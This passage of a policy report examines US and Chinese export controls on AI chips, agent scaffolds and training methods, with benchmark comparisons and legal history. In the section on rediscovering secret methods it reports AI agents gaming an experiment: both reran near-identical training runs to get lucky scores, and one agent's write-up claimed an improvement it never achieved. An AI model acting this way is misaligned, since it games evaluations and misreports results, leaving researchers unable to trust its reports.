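Rasser proposes that Congress create an independent review agency with a wider choice of remedies. For a narrow bypass, the agency might require only a fix and monitoring. For a more serious one, it could limit access or require more logging, and in an emergency it could restrict a model temporarily. It would review urgent claims within 72 hours and issue a written finding within 30 days. This approach might have worked well in June, when the eventual remedy was better filtering. But the centre that would do the technical work had only about 30 staff in July, so the agency would need many more people to meet these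 deadlines reliably.

Other critics think the order did lasting damage abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that foreign customers learned from it not to depend on American AI. They cite the Chinese company Z.ai, which released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 a day after the order and advertised access without borders. Training such a model takes much longer than a day, so the order can at most have changed the timing of the release or the advertising. They also report that Chinese open-weight models had reached about 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, up from less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024. That rise probably had more to do with price and quality than with the order's 18 days in June. Their worry is still plausible, because a foreign bank, for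 example, now has a concrete reason to keep a second supplier.

### Reaching remote computing through the chips

In November 2026 BIS found a way to restrict some remote access by controlling the chips in the data centre, based on who will use them. This approach does not require BIS to claim that the access itself is an export.

A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips may still be able to rent them in another country, train its model remotely and download the result. BIS had already tried to stop such companies from buying chips through their foreign branches. Since November 2023 an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any firm headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, including the firm's branches elsewhere. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) repeated this requirement.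 But the rule concerned the company that received the chips, so a foreign data centre not owned by such a firm could buy them and rent them out.

BIS began to address this in January 2026, when it licensed certain chips to China on the condition that the buyer screen customers and prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). The November rule goes much further. It took effect on November 19 and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), creates an end-use control on advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies from those same countries.

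Suppose a data centre in Finland orders several thousand American chips and plans to rent most of them remotely to a Chinese AI company. The supplier now needs a licence because of that plan, even though the chips will stay in Finland. This control would not apply if the data centre served only European hospitals.

BIS does not need a new theory of release for this, because a chip is subject to the EAR and sending it to Finland is an export. The advisory opinions on cloud computing can also remain in effect, because BIS does not treat the Chinese company's login as an export. BIS (2026) described the aim as preventing companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

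The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS believes companies might divert them from there. It exempts certain American-owned buyers, but their suppliers must report the sales.

The November rule is also more predictable than the June order. It is a published regulation that applies to every supplier, and it depends on where a customer company has its headquarters instead of each user's nationality. A Chinese engineer at a German firm can use the Finnish data centre without triggering it. But a Chinese company could conceal its identity by using a shell company registered elsewhere, and suppliers depend on data centres to find out who their customers are. There will presumably also be disputes over the meaning of "significant".

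The rule targets companies that rent large amounts of computing power, mostly to train or run their own models. A Chinese company that sends questions to an American model in the Finnish data centre also uses some of the centre's chips, but ordinary use would probably not count as significant, and use by a small group of hackers with a few accounts almost certainly would not.

BIS also cannot use this method for a model running in Virginia, because those chips never left the United States. For the same reason, a Chinese company could apparently still rent chips from a data centre there. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate that kind of access directly.

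## Agent scaffolds, the software around a model

A hosted model can only send back an answer. To repair a program or search a network, it needs an agent scaffold, also called a *harness*, which runs the model's commands and returns the results to it. Customers often install the scaffold on their own computers, even when the model stays on a server in the United States. Sending a copy of the scaffold to a customer abroad is therefore an export in the ordinary sense, unlike giving that customer access to the model.

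### Inside a simple coding agent

One of the simplest scaffolds is mini-swe-agent, a free program by researchers at Princeton and Stanford. Its core is about 100 lines of Python. Suppose a user asks it to fix a calculator that rounds numbers wrongly. The program sends the model standing instructions and the bug report. The model replies with a command, perhaps one that lists the calculator's files. The program runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model then reads a file, edits it and runs tests, one command at a time, until it reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps or cost.

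This agent has four parts:

- The *instructions* tell the model how to work and how to format a command.
- The *tool connection* passes commands to the computer. There is only one tool here, the standard command line.
- The *memory* is the list of all messages so far.
- The *control loop* repeats the cycle and ends it.

Commercial scaffolds are far larger. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) compared the source code of eleven coding scaffolds and counted 43 tools in Anthropic's Claude Code. Most of the extra code in the large products handles permissions, crashes, costs and add-ons. The small program's reported results on a standard coding test are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size.

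### How the EAR would treat each part

| Part | Usual form | Probable status under the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | English text | Free if published; otherwise unlisted, unless they explain how to make a listed item |
| Tool connections | Source code and short descriptions | Free if published; otherwise unlisted, except for some attack tools |
| Memory | A log of messages, files and results | Depends on what the log contains |
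| Control loop | Source code, or object code in some closed products | Free if published; otherwise usually EAR99 |

The EAR have no category for trade secrets. Secrecy matters only because an unpublished scaffold stays subject to the EAR. Even then, a general-purpose scaffold would normally be EAR99 and rarely need a licence.

Much of the work on agent scaffolds is already public. OpenAI's coding agent Codex is open source, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that most popular agents, including Claude Code, use the same basic loop. Requiring a licence to export that loop would come too late to stop it from spreading.

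Closed products are harder to classify. Giving object code to a foreign engineer in the United States is not a deemed export, but giving them source code can be. Companies often ship JavaScript programs with the names shortened and the spacing removed. People can hardly read this code, but a computer still has to translate it, so it is probably source code. A program that anyone can download is probably not "published" if its licence forbids passing it on.

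The prompts in a scaffold are hard to classify. The EAR define programs as instructions for a computer, and a model can now act on instructions in plain English, much as the judges in *Bernstein* predicted. BIS has apparently never said whether a prompt is software, technology or neither.

An agent's memory can create an export-control problem even if every other part of the scaffold is free of controls, because a colleague in Shanghai who opens the agent's log may find a controlled drawing in it.

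### How much a scaffold adds

Researchers measure a scaffold's contribution by keeping the model fixed and changing the software around it. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents try to fix real bugs in open-source projects. The simplest scaffold never retried a failed step or checked the model's work. The most complete one did both and could also return to an earlier state after a mistake.

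*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) compared three scaffolds that people use in practice, including mini-swe-agent, on 642 longer programming tasks. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) tested models in four scaffolds on long office-style workflows in several languages.

| Model | Test | Worst scaffold | Best scaffold | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | 52.5% | 65.5% | 13 |
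| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | 55.0% | 63.5% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | 52.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 95.6% | 96.6% | about 1 |
| Kimi K3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | PolyWorkBench | 69.8% | 92.3% | 22.5 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the scaffold often matters more than the model. In their test, changing the model within one scaffold moved scores by only 2.5 to 5 points. But the test's design favored this conclusion, because the three models they chose were close together on a leaderboard and their worst scaffold was deliberately bare. Dan and colleagues found instead that the model explained more of the variation in results (2.7 percent) than the scaffold did (0.3 percent). Their test was also limited, because two of the three models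 solved nearly every task and had little room to improve.

The effect of scaffolds can also vary widely between tests of the same model. A better scaffold raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points in the first test, but its score varied by less than one point across scaffolds in *PolyWorkBench*. A scaffold's value depends on the model, the task and the baseline, so officials have no fixed value to write into a control list entry.

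Expensive scaffold engineering doesn't always help either. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in METR's simple loop as in Claude Code, and GPT-5 did no better in Codex than in METR's own scaffold.

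Scaffolds may affect cost more than accuracy. In the 642-task test, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied 18 models on a public leaderboard and found that, in the most extreme cases, switching scaffolds cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy about a hundredfold. They compared mostly specialised scaffolds with one general-purpose scaffold, so that figure partly reflects how inefficient the general one was. Still, a country that cannot buy enough advanced chips benefits from any software that halves the computing it needs per task.

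### How long the advantage lasts

Newer models seem to achieve many of the gains from specialised scaffolds with only a simple one. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 percent on SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly matched the top score with 52.8 percent using mini-swe-agent, a scaffold of a hundred lines of code. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 76.8 percent with the same scaffold.

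Some scaffold features become useless when a newer model comes out. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early when it was running out of space for the conversation, so engineers added a feature that periodically cleared the conversation. The feature was "dead weight" with Opus 4.5, which did not have the problem.

Stronger models sometimes gain more from a better scaffold than weaker ones do. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of ten models by Hu and colleagues in which stronger models gained less when fixing reported bugs but more on open-ended programming. It also describes a test of general assistants in which the most capable model gained the most on the harder questions. Scaffolds may therefore stay useful longest on the difficult, loosely defined tasks that worry security officials.

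Rivals also copy each other quickly. Barbaste and colleagues compared the April and July 2026 versions of the same products and found that, in those three months, Codex had adopted the names Claude Code uses for its add-on commands, and its developers had written a tool to import Claude Code users' settings. Models can also do some of the work of improving scaffolds. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model examined its own failed attempts and proposed changes to its scaffold, and the system kept the changes that passed its tests.

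Claude Code's source code leaked on March 31, 2026, when Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in a routine update. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the file pointed to about 500,000 lines of code, which people copied across the internet within hours. PYMNTS's *Claude Leak Leaves Anthropic Fighting to Protect Its Edge* reports that Anthropic's copyright notices removed more than 8,000 copies and adaptations, though the company later narrowed its request to 96. A programmer then used AI tools to rewrite the program in other languages, and that version also spread. Export licensing could hardly have contained the code better than copyright law, which at least let Anthropic have copies taken down.

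Gundlach and colleagues point out that such a leak does less harm if the scaffold works well only with one company's models. A company can also run its scaffold on its own servers, as Anthropic does with Managed Agents, so customers never get a copy. This raises the same export question as a hosted model.

### The intrusion software entries of 2013

Governments have tried once before to control the software that surrounds a dangerous program. In 2011 and 2012, researchers and journalists found that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added entries for *intrusion software*. The term covers software that evades or defeats a computer's defences and then takes data, changes data, or makes a program run someone else's instructions.

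The entries covered the systems and programs for generating intrusion software, delivering it to a target and communicating with it afterwards, as well as the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. A company that sells the control console to a foreign police force therefore exports a listed item, but a traveller who crosses a border with an infected laptop does not. A scaffold has a similar role to the listed systems, because it delivers a model's commands to a computer and returns the results.

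In May 2015 BIS proposed to put the entries into American law. The rule would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and BIS would generally have refused one for tools that included unknown flaws, or *zero-days*. BIS received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile and many from people who defend computers.

Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's software and sends the company an explanation, with code that exploits the flaw to show that it is real. Her explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, so she might have needed a licence to send it. The rule would have been strictest on private reports like hers, which are the most responsible way to report a flaw. It excluded published information, but publishing the flaw before the company fixed it would help attackers.

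Large companies had the same problem internally. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its security staff work in many countries and discuss flaws every day. Makers of *penetration testing* tools, which break into a client's network with permission, objected because their products do the same things as an attacker's tools. BIS replied that it did not intend to control ordinary research, but its proposed text was much broader than this reply suggested.

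The United States went back to Wassenaar instead of adopting the rule. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology exchanged for *cyber incident response* or for *vulnerability disclosure*, which means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it or analysing it with them. They also substituted "command and control" for the vague wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software, and excluded software that only delivers updates the computer's owner has authorised.

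### The American rule of 2021

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally adopted the entries in October 2021. Its *Information Security Controls* (2021) explained that these tools could be used for surveillance, espionage or attacks on networks. BIS also created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*, the changes took effect on March 7, 2022, about seven weeks later than BIS had first planned.

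ACE lets an American company send a listed tool to most countries without applying for a licence, but whether it applies depends heavily on the customer. A company could normally use it to sell a penetration testing tool to a private bank in Saudi Arabia but not to a Saudi ministry. It would need a licence to sell to most private customers in China or Russia, though not for vulnerability disclosure. It cannot use the exception anywhere if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the tool to break into systems without the owner's permission.

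BIS said the exception covers most destinations, while DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) warned that its many conditions limit it to a narrow subset of transactions. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a company may be free to sell to most countries and still have to investigate each buyer.

Published tools remain free of export controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Releases Interim Final Rule on Export Controls for Cybersecurity Items* adds that published information can become subject to them when a company builds it into a proprietary product.

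These entries probably cover some agent scaffolds already. The entry for command and delivery software seems to fit a closed scaffold that a company specially designs to generate exploits, deliver them and manage the compromised computers. A general coding agent is not specially designed for these tasks, even if a user asks it to do them.

But the boundary is easy to cross. Nine of the eleven scaffolds that Barbaste and colleagues studied can load "skills", which are text files of instructions for a particular kind of task. An attacker could install an uncontrolled agent and add a file about breaking into networks. That file might count as technology for developing intrusion software, but it might also be a page of advice that any security course would give. BIS would have to control the text, which is where the 2015 proposal went wrong.

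### China's catalogue and TikTok

China controls know-how more directly. Since 2001 its government has published a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. To export a restricted technology, a company needs approval from commerce officials before it begins substantive negotiations, and then a licence for the signed contract. The rules cover transfers through sales, investment and technical cooperation, so selling a company can require a licence if the buyer also gets restricted technology.

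On August 28, 2020, China's Commerce and Science Ministries added 23 technologies to the country's list of restricted exports, including personalised information recommendation based on data analysis. President Trump had just ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app TikTok, and Microsoft and Oracle were interested in buying it. The most valuable part of the business was TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which chooses the next video for each user. Under the new rules, any sale that included the algorithm needed Beijing's consent. ByteDance said on August 30 that it would comply.

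ByteDance rejected Microsoft's offer in September and proposed a partnership with Oracle in which ByteDance would keep the algorithm. The catalogue was one reason the sale failed, but American courts also blocked parts of Trump's campaign against the app, and President Biden later dropped it. The catalogue entry still had an effect when Congress passed a new law forcing a sale, and the two governments settled on a licence for the algorithm. In January 2026 ByteDance moved the American business to a joint venture that retrains the algorithm on American users' data, and kept a stake of just under 20 percent.

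China doesn't appear to have publicly refused a licence. The entry worked because it let officials take part in the negotiations. It has no performance threshold, so it could cover an online shop's recommendations as well as TikTok's. An American entry worded this way would make companies apply for licences for a lot of ordinary software.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

The closest case to a government controlling a scaffold is China's treatment of Manus, an agent that can browse the web and write reports on its own. The start-up Butterfly Effect launched Manus in March 2025. According to one of the company's founders, Manus first ran on Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Alibaba's open Qwen models, so the company's own contribution was largely the scaffold. Other developers published an imitation, OpenManus, within days.

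Butterfly Effect had offices in Beijing and Wuhan but moved to Singapore in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion.

On January 8, 2026, China's Commerce Ministry announced a review of the Meta-Manus deal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision* (2026). Business Today's *China blocks Meta Manus deal amid rising scrutiny over AI tech transfers* (2026) reports that the ministry looked at the rules on technology exports, foreign investment and national security. China's technology export catalogue could have applied, since its 2020 revision restricted some technology for interacting with AI systems.

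In the end, China relied on its foreign investment rules. On April 27, the National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement that did not name Meta, according to ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*. The commission gave no detailed reasons. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes the decision as probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under review rules that took effect in 2021.

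Meta complied. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. In August Manus said it would operate independently again and would delete some users' data from the period since the purchase.

Officials conducting an investment review don't have to define a scaffold, because they can block the sale of a whole company, including its staff and their experience. That fits Bucy's view that know-how moves with people. But such reviews give companies little warning, and moving to Singapore did not protect Butterfly Effect. The order also could not undo what Meta's engineers had learned in the months before it.

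### List entry, end-use control or neither

The best argument for a list entry is that every supplier would know the rule in advance. The intrusion software entries show that officials can describe surrounding software by its purpose, and that exemptions can protect defenders. An entry for attack scaffolds would take the same approach and might need only a clarification of the existing text. An entry for capable scaffolds in general would be much harder to write. It would need a threshold, which would be hard to set because the same scaffold can add 13 points in one test and almost nothing in another. A description by function alone would cover thousands of ordinary programs.

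An end-use control avoids the definition because it depends on who the customer is. The military intelligence rule that Lutnick cited in June already works this way, so an American company could not freely sell a custom agent to military intelligence services in China or Russia. A separate rule restricts Americans from supporting these users even with items outside the EAR, which might cover an engineer who helps one adapt a published scaffold. End-use controls are limited because suppliers often don't know who their customers are, and anyone, including a spy, can download mini-swe-agent without permission.

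The argument against a new control is that the advantage from a better scaffold does not last long. Good scaffolds are free, competitors copy the rest within months, and the next model often makes the clever parts unnecessary. A licence requirement would mostly slow down American companies and the defenders who use the same tools. The argument is weakest for a secret scaffold developed together with an unreleased model, but the company that developed them already has strong reasons to keep both secret.

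The case against controlling general-purpose scaffolds is the most convincing. The existing entries and end-use rules are a reasonable way to control software built for attacks, provided BIS explains how they apply to prompts and skill files. Scaffolds matter more for controls on the models themselves. If officials classify weights by testing what a model can do, they need to test it in a good scaffold, because Claude Opus 4.8 could look harmless if it scored 70 percent in a weak scaffold but worrying if it scored 92 percent in a better one.

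## Capability research and training methods

Model weights and agent scaffolds are files. Capability research, which looks for methods that make AI models more capable, can also produce files, but some of its most valuable results are short enough to explain in conversation. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that developers had been making language models too large and training them on too little text. Its earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, about one per weight. Its new model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. The two took similar amounts of computing to train, and Chinchilla did better on most tests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the old proportions as a mistake that the field corrected only in 2022.

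DeepMind published its finding, so export controls don't apply to it. If the company had kept the finding secret, a rival could have learned it from a single remark by an employee.

### What the existing rules reach

| Kind of know-how | Example | Probable status under the EAR if unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | How a model chooses which of its weights to use for each token | EAR99 |
| Training recipe | The order of the training stages and the rewards used in each | EAR99, with a possible exception for attack tools |
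| Data methods | Rules for filtering text or generating practice problems | EAR99 |
| Failed experiments | A list of techniques that stopped working in larger models | Unclear |
| Judgement | A sense of which small experiments are worth repeating at full size | Nothing to control until somebody explains or demonstrates it |

BIS removed its only entry for model weights in November 2026, and no entry covers training methods in general. An American laboratory can therefore usually explain a secret method to a Chinese researcher in California without a licence.

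Under export controls, technology means information "necessary" for developing, producing or using an item, and failed experiments fit that definition badly. A list of forty techniques that did not work could save a rival months of effort, but nobody needs it to build a model. A company's lawyer could therefore argue that the list is not technology.

The exception for attack tools comes from the intrusion software entries. If a company trained a model solely to write attack programs, and BIS treated the model's weights as software, the company's unpublished training method might be listed technology.

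BIS can also control a method by restricting who may receive it. An exporter generally needs a licence to send anything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 information, to an organisation on BIS's Entity List. Z.ai has been on that list since January 2025, under its earlier name, Zhipu. An American researcher who joined Z.ai and told her new colleagues her old employer's secret training method would probably be making an unlicensed export. But a prosecutor would have to show that she shared the method rather than only using her general skill.

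### How fast methods improve

Researchers measure the value of better methods by how much less computing a developer needs to reach the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, so researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The team combined that scale with data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from computing and how much from better software. According to Epoch AI, they found that the training compute needed for the same result falls about sixfold each year.

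If the computation needed for a given result falls sixfold each year, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. A training run that needs 30,000 chips for about three months today would need 5,000 chips for the same period a year from now.

Other estimates differ widely. An earlier paper by Ho and colleagues, from 2024, found that the compute needed to reach a given capability through pretraining fell threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, included post-training and estimated a 16- to 60-fold yearly fall for models from 2023 to 2025.

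| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed | Operations needed a year later to match a 10²⁶ result |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| MIRI, low | 16 times | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| MIRI, high | 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

MIRI's figures probably overstate progress in the best methods. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay objected that they depend mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. An inefficient model is easy to beat with much less computing power. But the higher figures may still be relevant to export officials, who want to know how soon somebody else can match a particular American model, even if its developer trained it inefficiently.

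Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the recent growth in capabilities had come from algorithmic progress. He also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which require computing.

Progress in pretraining may be speeding up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. According to Radar Digital, measured capabilities have not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart and both before 2026, differ little in pretraining loss, so the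 progress between them was almost entirely in post-training and reasoning.

### Why controlling only the weights is not enough

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can use them immediately, but the weights lose value quickly. At the sixfold rate, a developer with up-to-date methods can train an equally good model a year later with a sixth of the computing. Someone who steals the methods needs chips to use them, but can then apply them to every later model. Losing the weights is therefore worse in the short run, but the methods probably matter more to a rival with its own chips and engineers. This parallels Bucy's comparison between products and know-how.

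Faster methods also undermine any fixed compute threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for regulating large developers, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. At a sixfold yearly improvement, lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ offsets only about 15 months of progress.

Stolen methods help a small group less than a large company. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) explains that many innovations bring little or no benefit in small training runs and more in large ones. In its hypothetical example, a technique saves about 10 percent at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Such a technique would also be easier to control by law, because it could meet the "required" test if BIS listed large models.

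Someone who steals today's methods also has to keep improving them. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. A rival with equally good staff but a tenth of the computing would progress about 35 percent as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but the calculation illustrates why chip controls also slow research.

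### Finding a secret method again

A government gains little by controlling a method that others will soon discover. AI agents could make rediscovery much easier, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an early test of this by Epoch AI. The researchers chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a post-training technique from a recent paper in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper, to invent a technique that worked as well. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

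Neither agent's method came close to matching the original technique. Under generous scoring, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the original technique's gain, but it also slowed training, and adjusting for this lowered the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although its write-up reported one. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs to get lucky scores, so the researchers had to check every result.

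Newer models whose training data probably included the paper also fell short. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the technique, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. Similarly, in the studies of lasers and bombs, people with written instructions still struggled to build the devices.

Other tests had mixed results. Prime Intellect, an AI company, also ran agents without internet access and found that none produced a fundamentally new training method. But in *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable improved on the best known solution to a small image-recognition training task, while two older models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, mostly made minor adjustments such as shortening the training schedule.

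Epoch AI's result is weak evidence that secrets are safe. It covers one technique and agents working alone, while a foreign laboratory would have experienced researchers directing the agents. Those researchers may also know what kind of approach has worked, which the agents did not. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and kept the details of its training secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, and published its method. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, released a comparable model on the same day. DeepSeek may have learned something from o1's answers, but OpenAI had hidden the model's raw reasoning, so the Chinese researchers presumably worked out much of the method themselves.

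People also take methods with them when they change jobs. The semiconductor engineer Liang Mong-song left the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC for its Korean competitor Samsung. Taiwan's courts found that he had given Samsung trade secrets and barred him from working there until the end of 2015. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Two years later, SMIC was mass-producing a much more advanced generation of chips. The court order kept him from working at Samsung for a time, but it did not stop SMIC from benefiting from his knowledge.

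AI researchers in California can change employers fairly freely because the state does not enforce most non-compete agreements. In 2025 the Chinese company Tencent hired Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, and made him its chief AI scientist. Such a move is legal and need not involve taking secret files. When somebody does take files, prosecutors tend to use trade secret law. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems.

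### Information that is born secret

The government cannot simply classify a company's training methods, because ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Directive 189 relies on this kind of classification to control research that the government funds. The Atomic Energy Act goes further by restricting information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel from the moment anyone creates it, inside or outside government. Lawyers call this information "born secret".

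The best-known test came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and said he had relied on public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. Judge Robert Warren, of the federal district court in western Wisconsin, blocked publication in March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought that it might help a medium-sized country build the weapon faster and that a wrong decision to allow publication could not be undone.

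The magazine appealed. A researcher found weapons reports that officials had mistakenly left on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, described much of the same design. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No appeals court ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

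The Act worked better inside the weapons programme than against Morland. The government ran or paid for nearly all the research, the staff had clearances, and a bomb also requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. The Act can also apply to private companies. The Australian company Silex had privately developed a process for enriching uranium with lasers, and in 2001 the Energy Department classified parts of it. But the process had one main commercial use, in a small and already heavily regulated industry.

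Many private companies do frontier AI research, and they employ many foreign nationals. The methods they develop also improve search engines, translation and medical software. A law that made "methods for improving AI models" secret from the moment of discovery would cover much of university computer science. A narrower law could cover, for example, techniques specifically for designing biological weapons, but these are mostly different from the general training methods that give American companies their lead.

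### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also covers private work, but only if someone applies for a patent. The Patent Office can then issue a renewable one-year order forbidding disclosure. An inventor who violates the order can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors who comply can claim compensation. In the early 2020s, about 6,000 orders were in effect, and the office was adding roughly a hundred a year, out of several hundred thousand applications.

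The system is manageable because inventors bring their secrets to the government and describe them precisely enough for an official to assess. Even so, it has led to mistakes. In 1978 the office imposed an order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, for an encryption device he had designed. His university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months.

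AI companies can easily avoid patent secrecy orders because they have little reason to patent their best training methods. A patent requires them to describe the method, and they would struggle to tell whether a competitor was using it in its own data centre. If the government started issuing secrecy orders on AI patents, companies would probably file fewer applications.

### Limits on what Americans may do

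Section 744.6 of the EAR controls people's activities. A "US person" must get a licence before supporting certain foreign projects, even if the work involves only public information. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. Support includes taking a job that the person knows may assist such a project.

The projects include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and the military intelligence services of certain countries. In October 2022 BIS added the production of advanced chips in China. Within days ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines, told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. The rule had an immediate effect because the factories were few, easy to identify, and dependent on foreign specialists to maintain their machines.

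US restrictions on helping Chinese companies train AI models are narrow. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that Americans may need a licence to help train a model for a company headquartered in China if they know the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. An American who helps a Beijing company improve a shopping assistant doesn't normally need a licence, although the same training methods might later improve a military model.

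BIS could add frontier AI training to the list of restricted projects. It would need to link the work to one of the purposes named in the statute, as it did in 2022 by arguing that advanced chips help develop weapons. Such a rule could stop senior American researchers from working for named Chinese laboratories, but not a Chinese researcher who learned a method in California and then went home, because she is no longer a US person after she leaves. Individual vetting at least gives officials a chance to consider her case before she learns the method.

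### Withholding by choice

AI companies already keep most training methods secret to protect their business. They sometimes also withhold results because publishing them would be dangerous. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic algorithms that Claude Mythos Preview helped find. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other was a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

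In December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and have restricted access to the findings. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

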